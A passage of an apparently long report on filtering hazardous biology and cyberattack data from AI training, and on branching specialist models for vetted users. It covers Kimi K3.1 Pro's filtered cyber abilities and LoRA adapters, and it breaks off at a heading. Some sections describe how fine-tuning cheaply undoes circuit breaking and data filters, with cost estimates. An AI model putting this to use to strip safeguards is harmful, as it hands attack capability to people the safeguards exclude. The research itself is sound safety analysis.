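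A developer will usually want the public model to refuse hazardous questions rather than invent answers. They also found that, after the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones, though one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Small models with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer may find it hard to set different rules for different parts of a removed field.

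### Training the missing field back in

O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo the effect of their own filter by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP papers. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 weight updates. They did four runs per model, two adjusting all the weights and two using LoRA adapters. They report that every model improved, but that the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model after fine-tuning.

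The researchers also ran the same test on an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. After only a little fine-tuning, that model's biology scores returned to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores.

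*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that reversing this filter by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens costs less than $100. The estimate assumes that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues needed on two H200 chips covered all four runs. One run that adjusts all the weights would then need about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Scaling down from the original training gives a similar figure, since 305 million tokens are about 0.055% of 550 billion, and 0.055% of 15,632 chip-hours is about 9.

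The same paper says the run recovers the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues found only a partial recovery for the $50. Closing the rest of the gap would cost more, though even ten times as much fine-tuning would cost only $500, compared with $31,000 for a second full run. It is less clear whether more passes over the same papers would be enough.

The estimate also leaves out the data and the skill to use it. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and dangerous material may be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. That argument is reasonable for fields where the important knowledge is scattered or unpublished, but weaker where anyone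 can download the relevant papers.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the removed text, which a developer would already have when making a specialist. They fine-tuned the models on the 80,000 removed mid-training documents with the highest hazard scores. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised the WMDP scores less than the WMDP papers did, especially when the models rated each option separately. The comparison favours the papers, since the WMDP questions come from them, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that using all the removed text would narrow the difference. Still, the result suggests that the text a filter removes is not the best training material for a specialist, and that a developer should choose that material more carefully. O'Brien has since proposed branching specialists from a filtered base in this way.

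In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests, filtering left larger models further behind the unfiltered model on medical text, but they needed a smaller share of their original training compute to match it. So a gap that widens with scale isn't necessarily harder to close.

### A closed library instead of a second model

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered model could use hazardous text in its prompt, using 1,000 new multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered twin when the abstract was in its prompt.

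This makes sense because the filter removed only one subject from the training data. From the rest, the model still learned general vocabulary, some basic biology and how to find an answer in a passage. The small remaining gap may come from background knowledge, since a reader who knows the field gets more out of the same abstract.

This is a weakness for open-weight models because anyone can supply the documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed-weight models could use it to serve vetted users. The developer would keep a library of dual-use documents on its own servers and let the filtered model search it only when a vetted user is asking. This is a form of retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

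Retrieval has large practical advantages over a second model. The developer needs only one set of weights, so vetted users get the same general abilities as the public, and the system never falls a model generation behind. A capability profile becomes a list of the document collections a user may access, and 16 profiles require hardly more resources than one. The developer can add a paper the day it appears, log every document a user retrieves, and withdraw access immediately.

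It is much less certain how well retrieval would work in actual research. In the experiment, the model received a single abstract containing the answer to a four-option question. A researcher designing a Lassa vaccine has to combine many papers, notice which ones conflict and remember results that nobody thought to search for. A model without knowledge of the field may search for the wrong thing or fail to detect that a retrieved paper is out of date. A test with perfect retrieval would not measure any of this.

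The papers' length is also a problem. The WMDP papers average about 6,200 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, about a third of a paper. Current models accept much longer inputs, but the whole collection is about 150 million tokens, so the search still has to select a tiny part of it for each question. Ten papers would add 62,000 tokens to a prompt, and the developer would pay to process each new set of papers, whereas a specialist is trained on the field once.

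The library also protects only information that outsiders can't find elsewhere. A member of the public can paste a hazardous paper into the filtered model's prompt and get the same help understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the paper could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. This is more true of experts than of novices, who may need the explanation more than the paper.

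Circuit breaking could help here. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to a filtered model, the model no longer answered the biology questions correctly, even when given the abstract. Their circuit breaking consists of LoRA adapters, so a developer with closed weights might attach them for the public and detach them for vetted users, who would also get the library. Nobody has shown that this works in a real product. Circuit breaking would offer little protection with open weights, because fine-tuning the model and supplying an abstract together defeated every defence they tried.

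Retrieval therefore seems most promising where vetted users mainly need facts from documents, such as which mutations a study observed or how a laboratory grew a virus. It is cheap, so it is worth trying before paying for a specialist model. A developer could measure what the filtered model still lacks by giving an unfiltered model the same library and comparing the two. Retrieval will probably help a security engineer less, because finding and exploiting a software flaw takes practised skill at reasoning about code, which a model is unlikely to learn from a few pages in its prompt.

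## Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without cyberattack data

Software exploitation is harder to filter out of a model than virology, because much of the ability is skill rather than factual knowledge. The only known comparison of a near-frontier model with and without the filtered data involves this kind of ability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from the later stages of its training. It reported scores for both the released model and a version trained with that material.

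Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3, released in July, that Moonshot AI post-trained with substantially more compute, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to Antipov's *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, though nobody at Moonshot had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It then removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

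Moonshot measured the result on its own test. In each task the model receives a program's source code, its binary (the file that a computer actually runs) and a short hint. It succeeds if it achieves arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run code of the attacker's choice. It gets up to three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

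| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, build without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

### How large the effect is

Filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points and doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Scores near the top of a scale can't differ by much, and allowing three attempts narrows the gap further. If all the tasks were equally hard, the unfiltered build would solve about 54% of them on a single attempt and the filtered build about 43%.

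Progress between versions gives another way to judge the size of the filter's effect. K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks after K3, and its unfiltered build scored 57 points higher than K3. At that pace, the filter set the model back by a little over two weeks, or about four weeks if one compares the odds of success instead of the percentages.

Even this may be too precise. All four scores in the table match a whole number of tasks out of 21, namely 19, 18, 17 and 7. If the test has fewer than 200 tasks, the total has to be a multiple of 21, and 21 itself seems most likely. The filter would then have lowered the model's score by two tasks. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two equally capable builds, though it could hardly explain the ten-task gap between K3 and the released model. It would be surprising if removing security data had no effect, but the test gives little information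 about the size of the effect.

### What branching late saves, and what it misses

The two builds share a pretrained base, so Moonshot had to repeat only the later training. That is still expensive for a model with so much reinforcement learning.

The unfiltered build may have needed almost no extra training. Moonshot found the problem when it saw the skill grow during development, so it must already have trained a good deal on the unfiltered data. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability late may therefore have most of a specialist model before deciding to make one. Maier describes the unfiltered build as a checkpoint, a saved state of a model in training. If Moonshot trained it for less time than the released model, the comparison understates the filter's effect.

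The drawback of this saving is that the filter can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining. NVIDIA's description of K3 notes that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the pretraining datasets, so outsiders don't know how much security text the base model was trained on. A large sample of the web would ordinarily include many reports of security flaws, discussions of how they work, and the code that fixed them. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering lost most of its effect when it began 40% of the way through training, and Moonshot's filter began after pretraining had ended.

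The released K3.1 Pro is therefore only partly hazard-filtered. Its remaining cyberattack ability could come from security knowledge in the base model that it learned to use through reinforcement learning on other tasks, from general coding skill, or from security material that slipped through the filter. Comparing two models built from the same base can't distinguish between these explanations. That would take a third model pretrained on filtered data, which means paying for the second pretraining run that late branching avoids.

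### Why coding skill carries over

According to Antipov, Moonshot's own explanation is that as a model improves at general skills (programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions), it also improves at security tasks, even after the developer stops training it on them.

This is plausible because a programmer tracking down an ordinary bug does nearly everything that an attacker does to exploit a flaw. The attacker has to understand unfamiliar code, predict how a program will handle unusual input, write a program of their own, run it, and learn from its failure. The main difference is that the programmer ends by repairing the flaw instead of using it.

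The security company Irregular saw something similar in the older model. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was more reliable over long sessions than earlier open models because it kept track of the state of an attack, interpreted tool feedback correctly and recovered from failed approaches. Any agent working on a large software project needs the same abilities.

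Virology is different because a model can't work out its facts, such as which mutation a laboratory observed, by general reasoning. In software, the source code contains most of the relevant facts. Moonshot's test includes that code and a hint, so the model mostly needs skill.

K3.1 Pro's exploitation score was more than double K3's, but its score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks was 61.2%, only about five points higher than K3's. This difference seems to count against this account, but small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long task, as in the earlier 20-step example. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how many steps Moonshot's tasks take, so it is unclear how much of the increase in the exploitation score this explains.

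K3 itself is a better objection. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. Yet K3 was already good at programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so such outputs would have taught K3 to code without teaching it to attack.

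If that is right, a shortage of security data can hold back a model that is good at programming, at least for a while. But the released K3.1 Pro gained 48 points over K3 with the security data removed from its later training, which suggests the shortage matters less. Most likely, specialised data speeds up learning the skill, but enough general training produces most of the skill without it.

### How different a cyber specialist could be

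The public model solves 17 tasks for every 19 that the unfiltered specialist solves, though this difference may not be real. A security engineer would therefore gain rather little from the specialist on tasks like Moonshot's, and an attacker limited to the public model would lose equally little. This overlap in skill limits both the specialist's value and the protection the public gets from withholding it.

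The gap might be wider on other work. Moonshot's test starts from a known flaw and a hint, but an engineer auditing a company's software has to find the flaw first, often without knowing whether one exists. Knowledge of past attacks, obscure systems and how defenders detect an intruder could matter more there. A test without hints would better measure what a vetted user gains.

A developer could widen the gap in cyberattack ability between the two models by removing more from the public model's training, such as debugging or low-level programming. That would damage a product that people buy largely for its coding. Moonshot reports that its narrower filter left ordinary programming ability high. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scores 65.7%, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This shows that the public model is good at coding, but measuring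 how much the filter reduced its ability would require the unfiltered build's score on the same test.

For security work, it may therefore be more useful for public and specialist models to differ in which requests they refuse than in their knowledge. A developer can change what a model refuses without changing its knowledge.

### What Moonshot and outsiders have tested

Moonshot trained both filtered and unfiltered builds of K3.1 Pro, at least for measurement, but has released only the filtered one. It offers that model and a faster variant called Highspeed through its apps and API. It has not announced access to the unfiltered build for anyone, including vetted security teams.

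It also has not reported trying to restore the removed ability by fine-tuning. Antipov pointed out shortly after the launch that nobody yet knew how hard this would be. Just holding the weights in memory takes about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight, or five servers with eight H100s each, and training needs more. The model's size may deter a casual attacker more than the filter does. An attacker also has little reason to restore the ability when the downloadable model already solves four-fifths of the test, and would probably do better to [add security data](#) for the particular kind of target they want to attack.

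The first substantial outside test of K3.1 Pro was published on 8 December, a month after the weights were released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Faisal (2026) reports the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On the easiest range, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder one, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Both failed all 12 attempts on the hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved in every completed run.

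These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they show that the filtered model can still carry out serious attacks. It also refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had reduced the model's capabilities but apparently had not trained it to refuse such work, so the testers had no safeguard to remove.

AISI did not check Moonshot's comparison, however. It ran the model through the API rather than from the downloaded weights, did not test exploit development, and had no unfiltered build to compare it with. No outside group appears to have published an attempt to restore the missing skill since the weights came out.

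### Moonshot's case for release

Moonshot says it aims to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It does not argue that the released model is harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, particularly those responsible for old software that rarely gets a security review.

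AISI's comparison fits the claim about the frontier, since Mythos 5 was about four and a half months old when K3.1 Pro appeared. But a closed model that has been public for three months still has its developer's classifiers and account checks, which an open model lacks. AISI also calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level on its ranges, so Moonshot can follow its principle and still release an attack capability that nobody could previously download. Because the frontier keeps advancing, the principle also permits a more dangerous release every few months.

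On Moonshot's exploitation test, the rival DeepSeek model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro but lower than the unfiltered build. The filter was just enough to keep Moonshot from setting a new record on that test among the open models in the table. With 21 tasks, though, the three models would be one task apart.

Moonshot wrote the test, ran it and chose which results to publish. The case for release depends on a comparison with closed models that, Maier notes, outsiders can't check. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of ExploitBench's, which suggests that Moonshot's tasks are easier or that the hints help a great deal. K3's overall ExploitBench score of 32% isn't directly comparable to its 33.3% on Moonshot's test, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress.

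The argument about defenders is partly right, since a team with an old system and a small budget can run an open model on code it would not send to another company. But the filter weakens the model for that team just as it does for an attacker. If Moonshot believes better tools help defenders, it could host the unfiltered build on its own servers for vetted security teams and monitor how they use it.

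## Adding dual-use data back to a filtered language model

Moonshot's two builds of Kimi K3.1 Pro share a base that had probably already learned a lot about security. In 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, proposed a stricter version in which the developer filters the data from the beginning, so that the shared base lacks knowledge of the hazardous field.

### O'Brien's proposal

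O'Brien proposes model branching, with the split after mid-training. The developer filters the pretraining and mid-training data, trains the base model, and then copies it. One copy goes straight into ordinary post-training and becomes the general model, which O'Brien expects to serve more than 99% of users. Its dual-use knowledge would be limited, though perhaps enough to help someone in the first year of a PhD.

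The developer continues pretraining the other copy on the text the filter removed and any other sensitive text they hold, then applies ordinary post-training to it as well. Only people who have registered in advance, such as biologists, can use this copy.

The plan assumes that a small number of scientists need the knowledge and that most of the danger comes from the general public. If so, the developer can use a broad filter, because the harmless biology papers it catches are given back to the specialist model. With a single model, those papers would be lost to every user. However, a broad filter leaves the specialist model with more to learn late in training. The plan also does not protect against a dangerous person who manages to register.

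Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training so that the weights stabilize. A copy split off this late needs a higher rate again to learn a new field, and raising the rate can disrupt what the model has already learned.

### Why post-training comes after the split

Continued pretraining on papers and web pages pushes a post-trained model back towards merely continuing documents. A developer who adds this data after post-training therefore has to restore the behavior that post-training taught.

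*Primus* (2025), a project to train cybersecurity models, used the riskier order. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, continued pretraining it on security text, and then restored its ability to follow instructions with more fine-tuning. Cisco used O'Brien's order for the security model described in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), continuing to pretrain the base version of the same Llama model and then post-training it.

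Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, tested all of these models on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions:

| Model | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.8% |
| Primus, after continued pretraining | 68.9% |
| Primus, after repair | 73.6% |
| Cisco's model, post-trained last | 76.2% |

The two projects used different data, so the order of training may not fully explain the difference between them. The nine-point drop within Primus is better evidence because it comes from a single line of models.

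Leaving post-training until last has other advantages. During reinforcement learning, a model practises using what it has already learned, so a specialist can't practise using virology it hasn't yet learned. The two models also need to refuse different requests. If the developer trained the shared model to refuse questions about enhancing viruses, the developer would later have to undo that training in the specialist.

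### A direct test of branching

The July 2026 study by Roland and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of O'Brien's plan. The general text for their 800-million-weight models consisted of 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, 2.4 billion of computer code and 160 million of general scientific papers. The dual-use text contained about 40 million tokens for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software.

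The general papers are a control. They went through the same processing as the dual-use papers, so a model trained only on general text would still have trained on text in the format of a scientific paper. Differences in the scores should then reflect the subject rather than the format.

Roland and colleagues compared several ways of producing five versions of the model, one with general knowledge only and four with one extra field each:

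- **Separate filtered runs.** They trained each version from scratch.
- **Full fine-tuned copies.** They trained one base on general text, copied it for each field, and continued training all the weights. For every batch of dual-use text, the copy also trained on four batches of general text as rehearsal.
- **LoRA adapters.** They froze the same kind of base and trained an adapter of about 49 million weights for each field, with one batch of general text for every batch of dual-use text.
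- **Post-hoc unlearning.** They trained a model on everything and then used a method called MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty whenever it processes text from an unwanted field.

The separate runs used five times the compute of one ordinary run, while the two kinds of branching had to fit within the budget of a single run. The study's main subject is a fifth method, based on removable modules.

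### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues scored these models by the compute ratio, the share of an all-data baseline's training at which the baseline reached the same loss. To find that point, they measured the baseline's loss on each field about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to the results:

*L*(*s*) = *a* / (*s* + *s*₀)^*q*

Here *s* is the number of training steps so far, and *a*, *s*₀ and *q* are constants that fit the curve to one field. Turning the formula round gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached any particular loss ℓ:

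*S*(ℓ) = (*a* / ℓ)^(1/*q*) − *s*₀

The compute ratio divides the steps that match the tested model by the steps that match the finished baseline:

compute ratio = *S*(loss of the tested model) / *S*(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology, *q* is 0.1, and *s*₀ is zero. A specialist with a loss of 2.55 matches the baseline at about step 16,400, so its compute ratio is 0.82. A filtered model with a loss of 3.00 matches it at about step 3,200, for a ratio of 0.16. The specialist's loss is only 2% higher than the baseline's final loss, but the baseline reaches it with 18% less training. A model with a loss lower than the baseline's final loss has a ratio above 1.

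### Small models, where general ability fell

Roland and colleagues first tried the methods on models with 26 million weights, trained on two million short children's stories. Each story belongs to one of 48 topics, and four of these, including alien encounters, stood in for the hazardous fields. The last column gives the ratio on removed topics after an attacker fine-tunes the model on 128 text samples from each topic.

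| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Full fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even a model that never saw a story about aliens scores 0.78 on removed topics, because predicting such a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. The branched models score lower, but they are weaker on all stories, so their lower scores don't show that branching removes a topic more thoroughly. Unlearning clearly did worst, since a little fine-tuning brought performance on the removed topics almost back to the baseline.

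The general scores of 0.84 and 0.87 are probably low largely because the shared base got less training, rather than because of the loss of general ability that people fear from branching. The base got less training because the branches had to fit within the budget of one run. Four topics out of 48 are about 8% of the data if the topics are equally common. The branches trained on two batches of general stories for every batch from their topic, so together they would have used about a quarter of the budget if each made one pass over its topic. A base that stops training three-quarters of the way through will score well below 1 even if it later forgets nothing.

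A developer could avoid this by training the branches in addition to a full run, but each branch still involves a trade-off. When Roland and colleagues increased the share of general stories in the adapters' training, the general score rose from 0.82 to 0.90, while the score on the kept topic fell from 1.06 to 0.90.

### Near-parity at 800 million weights

With the larger models and real dual-use text, the differences almost disappeared. The base with a LoRA adapter scored about 1 on general text, compared with 0.99 for the separate runs, and about 0.95 on virology with the virology adapter attached. The full copies did about as well. Roland and colleagues also say in their summary of the study that the adapters did better than the separate runs on the fields they were meant to keep.

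Both kinds of branching also removed the other fields about as well as filtering did, as expected, since the base never trained on them. Deleting an adapter restores the filtered base exactly. Unlearning failed again because fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

Model size may not be the only reason for this improvement, because the amount of removed text also fell, from about 8% of the data in the story experiment to 1% here. As a result, the branches took only about 3% to 5% of the training budget.

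A further experiment helps separate the two explanations. Roland and colleagues kept the dual-use text at 1% of the general text and trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The virology adapter stayed close to a separate run at every size, including the smallest, which is only about twice as large as the story models. The share of removed text therefore seems to matter more than model size. The evidence is weaker at 2 and 5 billion weights, where they trained only one model per method.

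Real filters can remove a lot of data. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* dropped 8.42% of pretraining documents, which is much closer to the share in the story experiment than to the 1% in the larger one. Roland and colleagues expect the methods' results to differ more if the removed text makes up more of the data or if the developer trains on it several times, which is why they call their setting favourable to LoRA.

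Even in this setting, attaching several adapters at once made every score worse, so a user who needs two fields may need an adapter trained on both. When half the data had no labels, the shared base also trained on some hazardous text, as it would with any filter that misses some of it.

### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter is small, so a large enough field will not fit in it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much an adapter can hold. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model that gets better at predicting a sequence must have stored it.

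The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 when Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of the same model. Adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Roland and colleagues had put their adapters on the MLP layers.

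The amount of information in the text is harder to estimate. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts it at roughly one bit per token for typical training data. A model would need to store that much to memorise the text completely, and should need less to learn the useful part.

These figures allow a rough check on how far the 800-million-weight result might carry over to larger models. The table assumes that the filter removes 0.25% of the data for one field and that the adapter is about 6% of the size of the model, as in that experiment. The second row uses the size and training data of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The third row describes an invented, very large model.

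| Model and training data | Removed text | Room in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens | 0.04 billion bits | 0.1–0.17 billion bits |
| 8 billion weights, 36 trillion tokens | 90 billion bits | 1–1.7 billion bits |
| 1 trillion weights, 30 trillion tokens | 75 billion bits | 120–210 billion bits |

In the tested model, the adapter had more than twice the capacity it needed. In a small model trained on an enormous amount of text, the removed field would contain more than fifty times as much information as the adapter could hold. The largest models train on far fewer tokens per weight, so they may be closer to the tested model. But if the filter removed 5% of the data instead of 0.25%, even the trillion-weight model's adapter could hold only about a tenth of the 1.5 trillion bits required.

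Thinking Machines Lab found that an adapter matches full fine-tuning until roughly the point where it runs out of capacity, after which it still learns, but less from each additional step. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) had already seen this pattern in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, training adapters of different sizes in some runs and all the weights in others.

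On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, full fine-tuning reached 26.3%. The best adapter reached 22.4% after all 20 billion tokens, about what full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. The gap was wider in mathematics, at 29.3% against 20.3%. An adapter as large as the best one, fitted to a similar model, has about 0.7 billion weights. It can store perhaps 2 billion bits, far fewer than 20 billion tokens would fill.

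However, the adapters damaged general ability less than full training did. After the code training, the model with an adapter averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for the fully trained model. After the mathematics training, the averages were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 61.3%. Biderman and colleagues note that the mathematical web pages are mostly English sentences, which probably kept the model closer to its original training. Virology papers are also mostly English prose, so an adapter may preserve general ability only slightly better than full training there. The advantage could matter more for a security specialist that trains on a lot of code.

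A developer can use a larger adapter or train a full copy of the model. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds as much compute per pass over the data as full fine-tuning, so the main drawback of a full copy would be losing the savings from serving both models on shared weights.

That saving is hard to combine with O'Brien's order of training. If the developer post-trains the public copy in the usual way, its weights change, so it can no longer share them with a specialist built on the original base. The developer could instead freeze the filtered base permanently and post-train both models with adapters too. This could work, since Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on typical post-training datasets. In reinforcement learning, it did so even with the smallest possible adapters, because each attempt provides little information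 beyond whether it succeeded. But those experiments used much shorter reinforcement learning than frontier models now get, and they didn't involve a filtered base.

### What late training costs

A full copy has room for the new field, but it can lose some of its earlier knowledge. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) tracked this process by continuing to pretrain OpenLlama-3B, a model with three billion weights, on 50 billion tokens of medical text and testing it every 5 billion tokens.

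The model's score on medical exams fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting point. Its scores on common-sense tests showed the same dip. Meanwhile, the model got steadily better at predicting medical text. Guo and colleagues think it was learning medicine all along but had temporarily lost some of its ability to do the tasks in the tests.

This is a reason to be cautious about the near-parity at 800 million weights, because the compute ratio measures only how well a model predicts text. A branch could score 0.95 on virology and still be in such a dip. Roland and colleagues used too little dual-use text to tell whether a longer branch would go through one, and they didn't test their models on tasks.

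The dip also wastes compute, and Guo and colleagues found ways to reduce it. They picked the best 5 billion medical tokens and trained on them several times, instead of training on all 50 billion once. They also kept the proportions of the original pretraining data, replacing only the general web pages with medical text. These changes raised the average medical score from 36.2% to 40.7% while using 40% of the original training budget. The score peaked at the fourth pass, which fits earlier findings that models gain little from more than four passes over the same text.

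It is still unclear how much general text a specialist needs as rehearsal. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model kept much of its earlier knowledge when only 10% of the later training was rehearsal, and that it forgot less when the rehearsal text covered a wide range of facts. Other projects use much more. In the 800-million-weight test, rehearsal made up half of the training for the adapters and four-fifths for the full copies.

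The base model's developer has an advantage here because it can rehearse with the original pretraining data. *Replay on Demand* (2026) had that data for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models but had to use substitute text with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose training data is not public. It warns that a model's loss on substitute text may be a less reliable measure of what the model is forgetting. Outsiders who specialise a downloaded model usually have this problem.

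Rehearsal protects old knowledge, but it may not make up for training on a field late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models trained on a specialist field during pretraining with models trained on it only afterwards. The first group performed better regardless of the amount of rehearsal, and its lead was largest when the field was scarce in the general data. A filtered base model is the extreme case, since the developer has tried to remove the field completely.

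The score of 0.95 on virology seems to contradict this, though perhaps only in part, since it still leaves a small gap and 40 million tokens may be too few for the advantage of early training to show. The story models scored 1.03 on their kept topics after full fine-tuning, which suggests that a small subject can benefit from being the last thing the model trains on. For a field with billions of tokens, the finding from *The Finetuner's Fallacy* is probably the safer guide. Before committing to the plan, a developer could test this by training a small filtered base, branching it, and comparing the result with an unfiltered model of the same size.

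### Specialist models that already exist

Companies and universities have made many specialist models by continued pretraining, though they usually start from ordinary base models rather than filtered ones. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, a base model for security that Cisco made by training Llama 3.1-8B on about 5 billion tokens of security text, with no general text to help it retain its earlier abilities. Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage by training Qwen3-8B on about 12 billion tokens, mostly security-related web pages mixed with general educational text.

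Both teams tested their models on root-cause mapping, in which the model gets a description of a software flaw and has to name the type of weakness behind it.

| Model | Root-cause mapping, before and after | MMLU (academic subjects), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 63.0% → 72.0% | 61.7% → 59.3% |
| RedSage-8B | 63.5% → 78.4% | 78.7% → 77.8% |

RedSage gained more and lost less. Rehearsal may be part of the reason, but the models also started from different base models and were trained on different security text.

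Continued pretraining helps most with root-cause mapping, because that task depends on knowing a particular catalogue of weaknesses. Across all nine columns of security results that Suryanto and colleagues report, the average rose only from 80.8% to 84.6%. Several scores barely moved, and one fell by about a point. The base models had already seen a lot of security text, so these projects added to existing knowledge. A specialist built from a filtered base could gain much more, but it would also have to learn much more before it was useful.

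The quality of the added text mattered more than the amount. Suryanto and colleagues trained one version only on the filtered web pages, which raised its average to 82.7%. Another version, trained only on hand-picked manuals, reference works and descriptions of attacks, reached 84.5% with less than a tenth as much text. Combining the two sets added almost nothing. These results agree with the medical experiments and with the comparison of training texts in *Deep Ignorance*. A smaller, selected set would also make the branch cheaper to train.

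In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) converted databases of molecules, proteins, genomes and cells into 52.6 billion tokens of text. Training a 16-billion-weight model on this collection more than doubled its overall score on their biology test and left its general language ability nearly intact. The model also outperformed a version trained further on web text alone, so the gain didn't come simply from longer training. However, the test favours the model because Seo and colleagues designed it to match the collection. Some questions have the same format as the training examples, though they concern different molecules and proteins, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer that kind of question.

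The choice of base model can matter more than the specialist training. In security tests by Suryanto and colleagues, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.8% before any specialist training, while Foundation-Sec-8B, a specialist built on the older Llama, averaged 76.9%. A security team using the older specialist would have done better to switch to the newer general model. If the developer had filtered security data out of that model's training set, the team might have had to wait for someone to build a new specialist from it.

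## Adding viral data back to filtered protein and genome models

Protein and genome models allow a fuller test of branching than the language-model experiments did. They are small enough for researchers to train matched filtered and unfiltered versions at several sizes, and their data comes with labels. A protein's database entry names its source organism, so a filter can find viral proteins without inferring a document's topic.

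### What the models predict, and why developers leave out viruses

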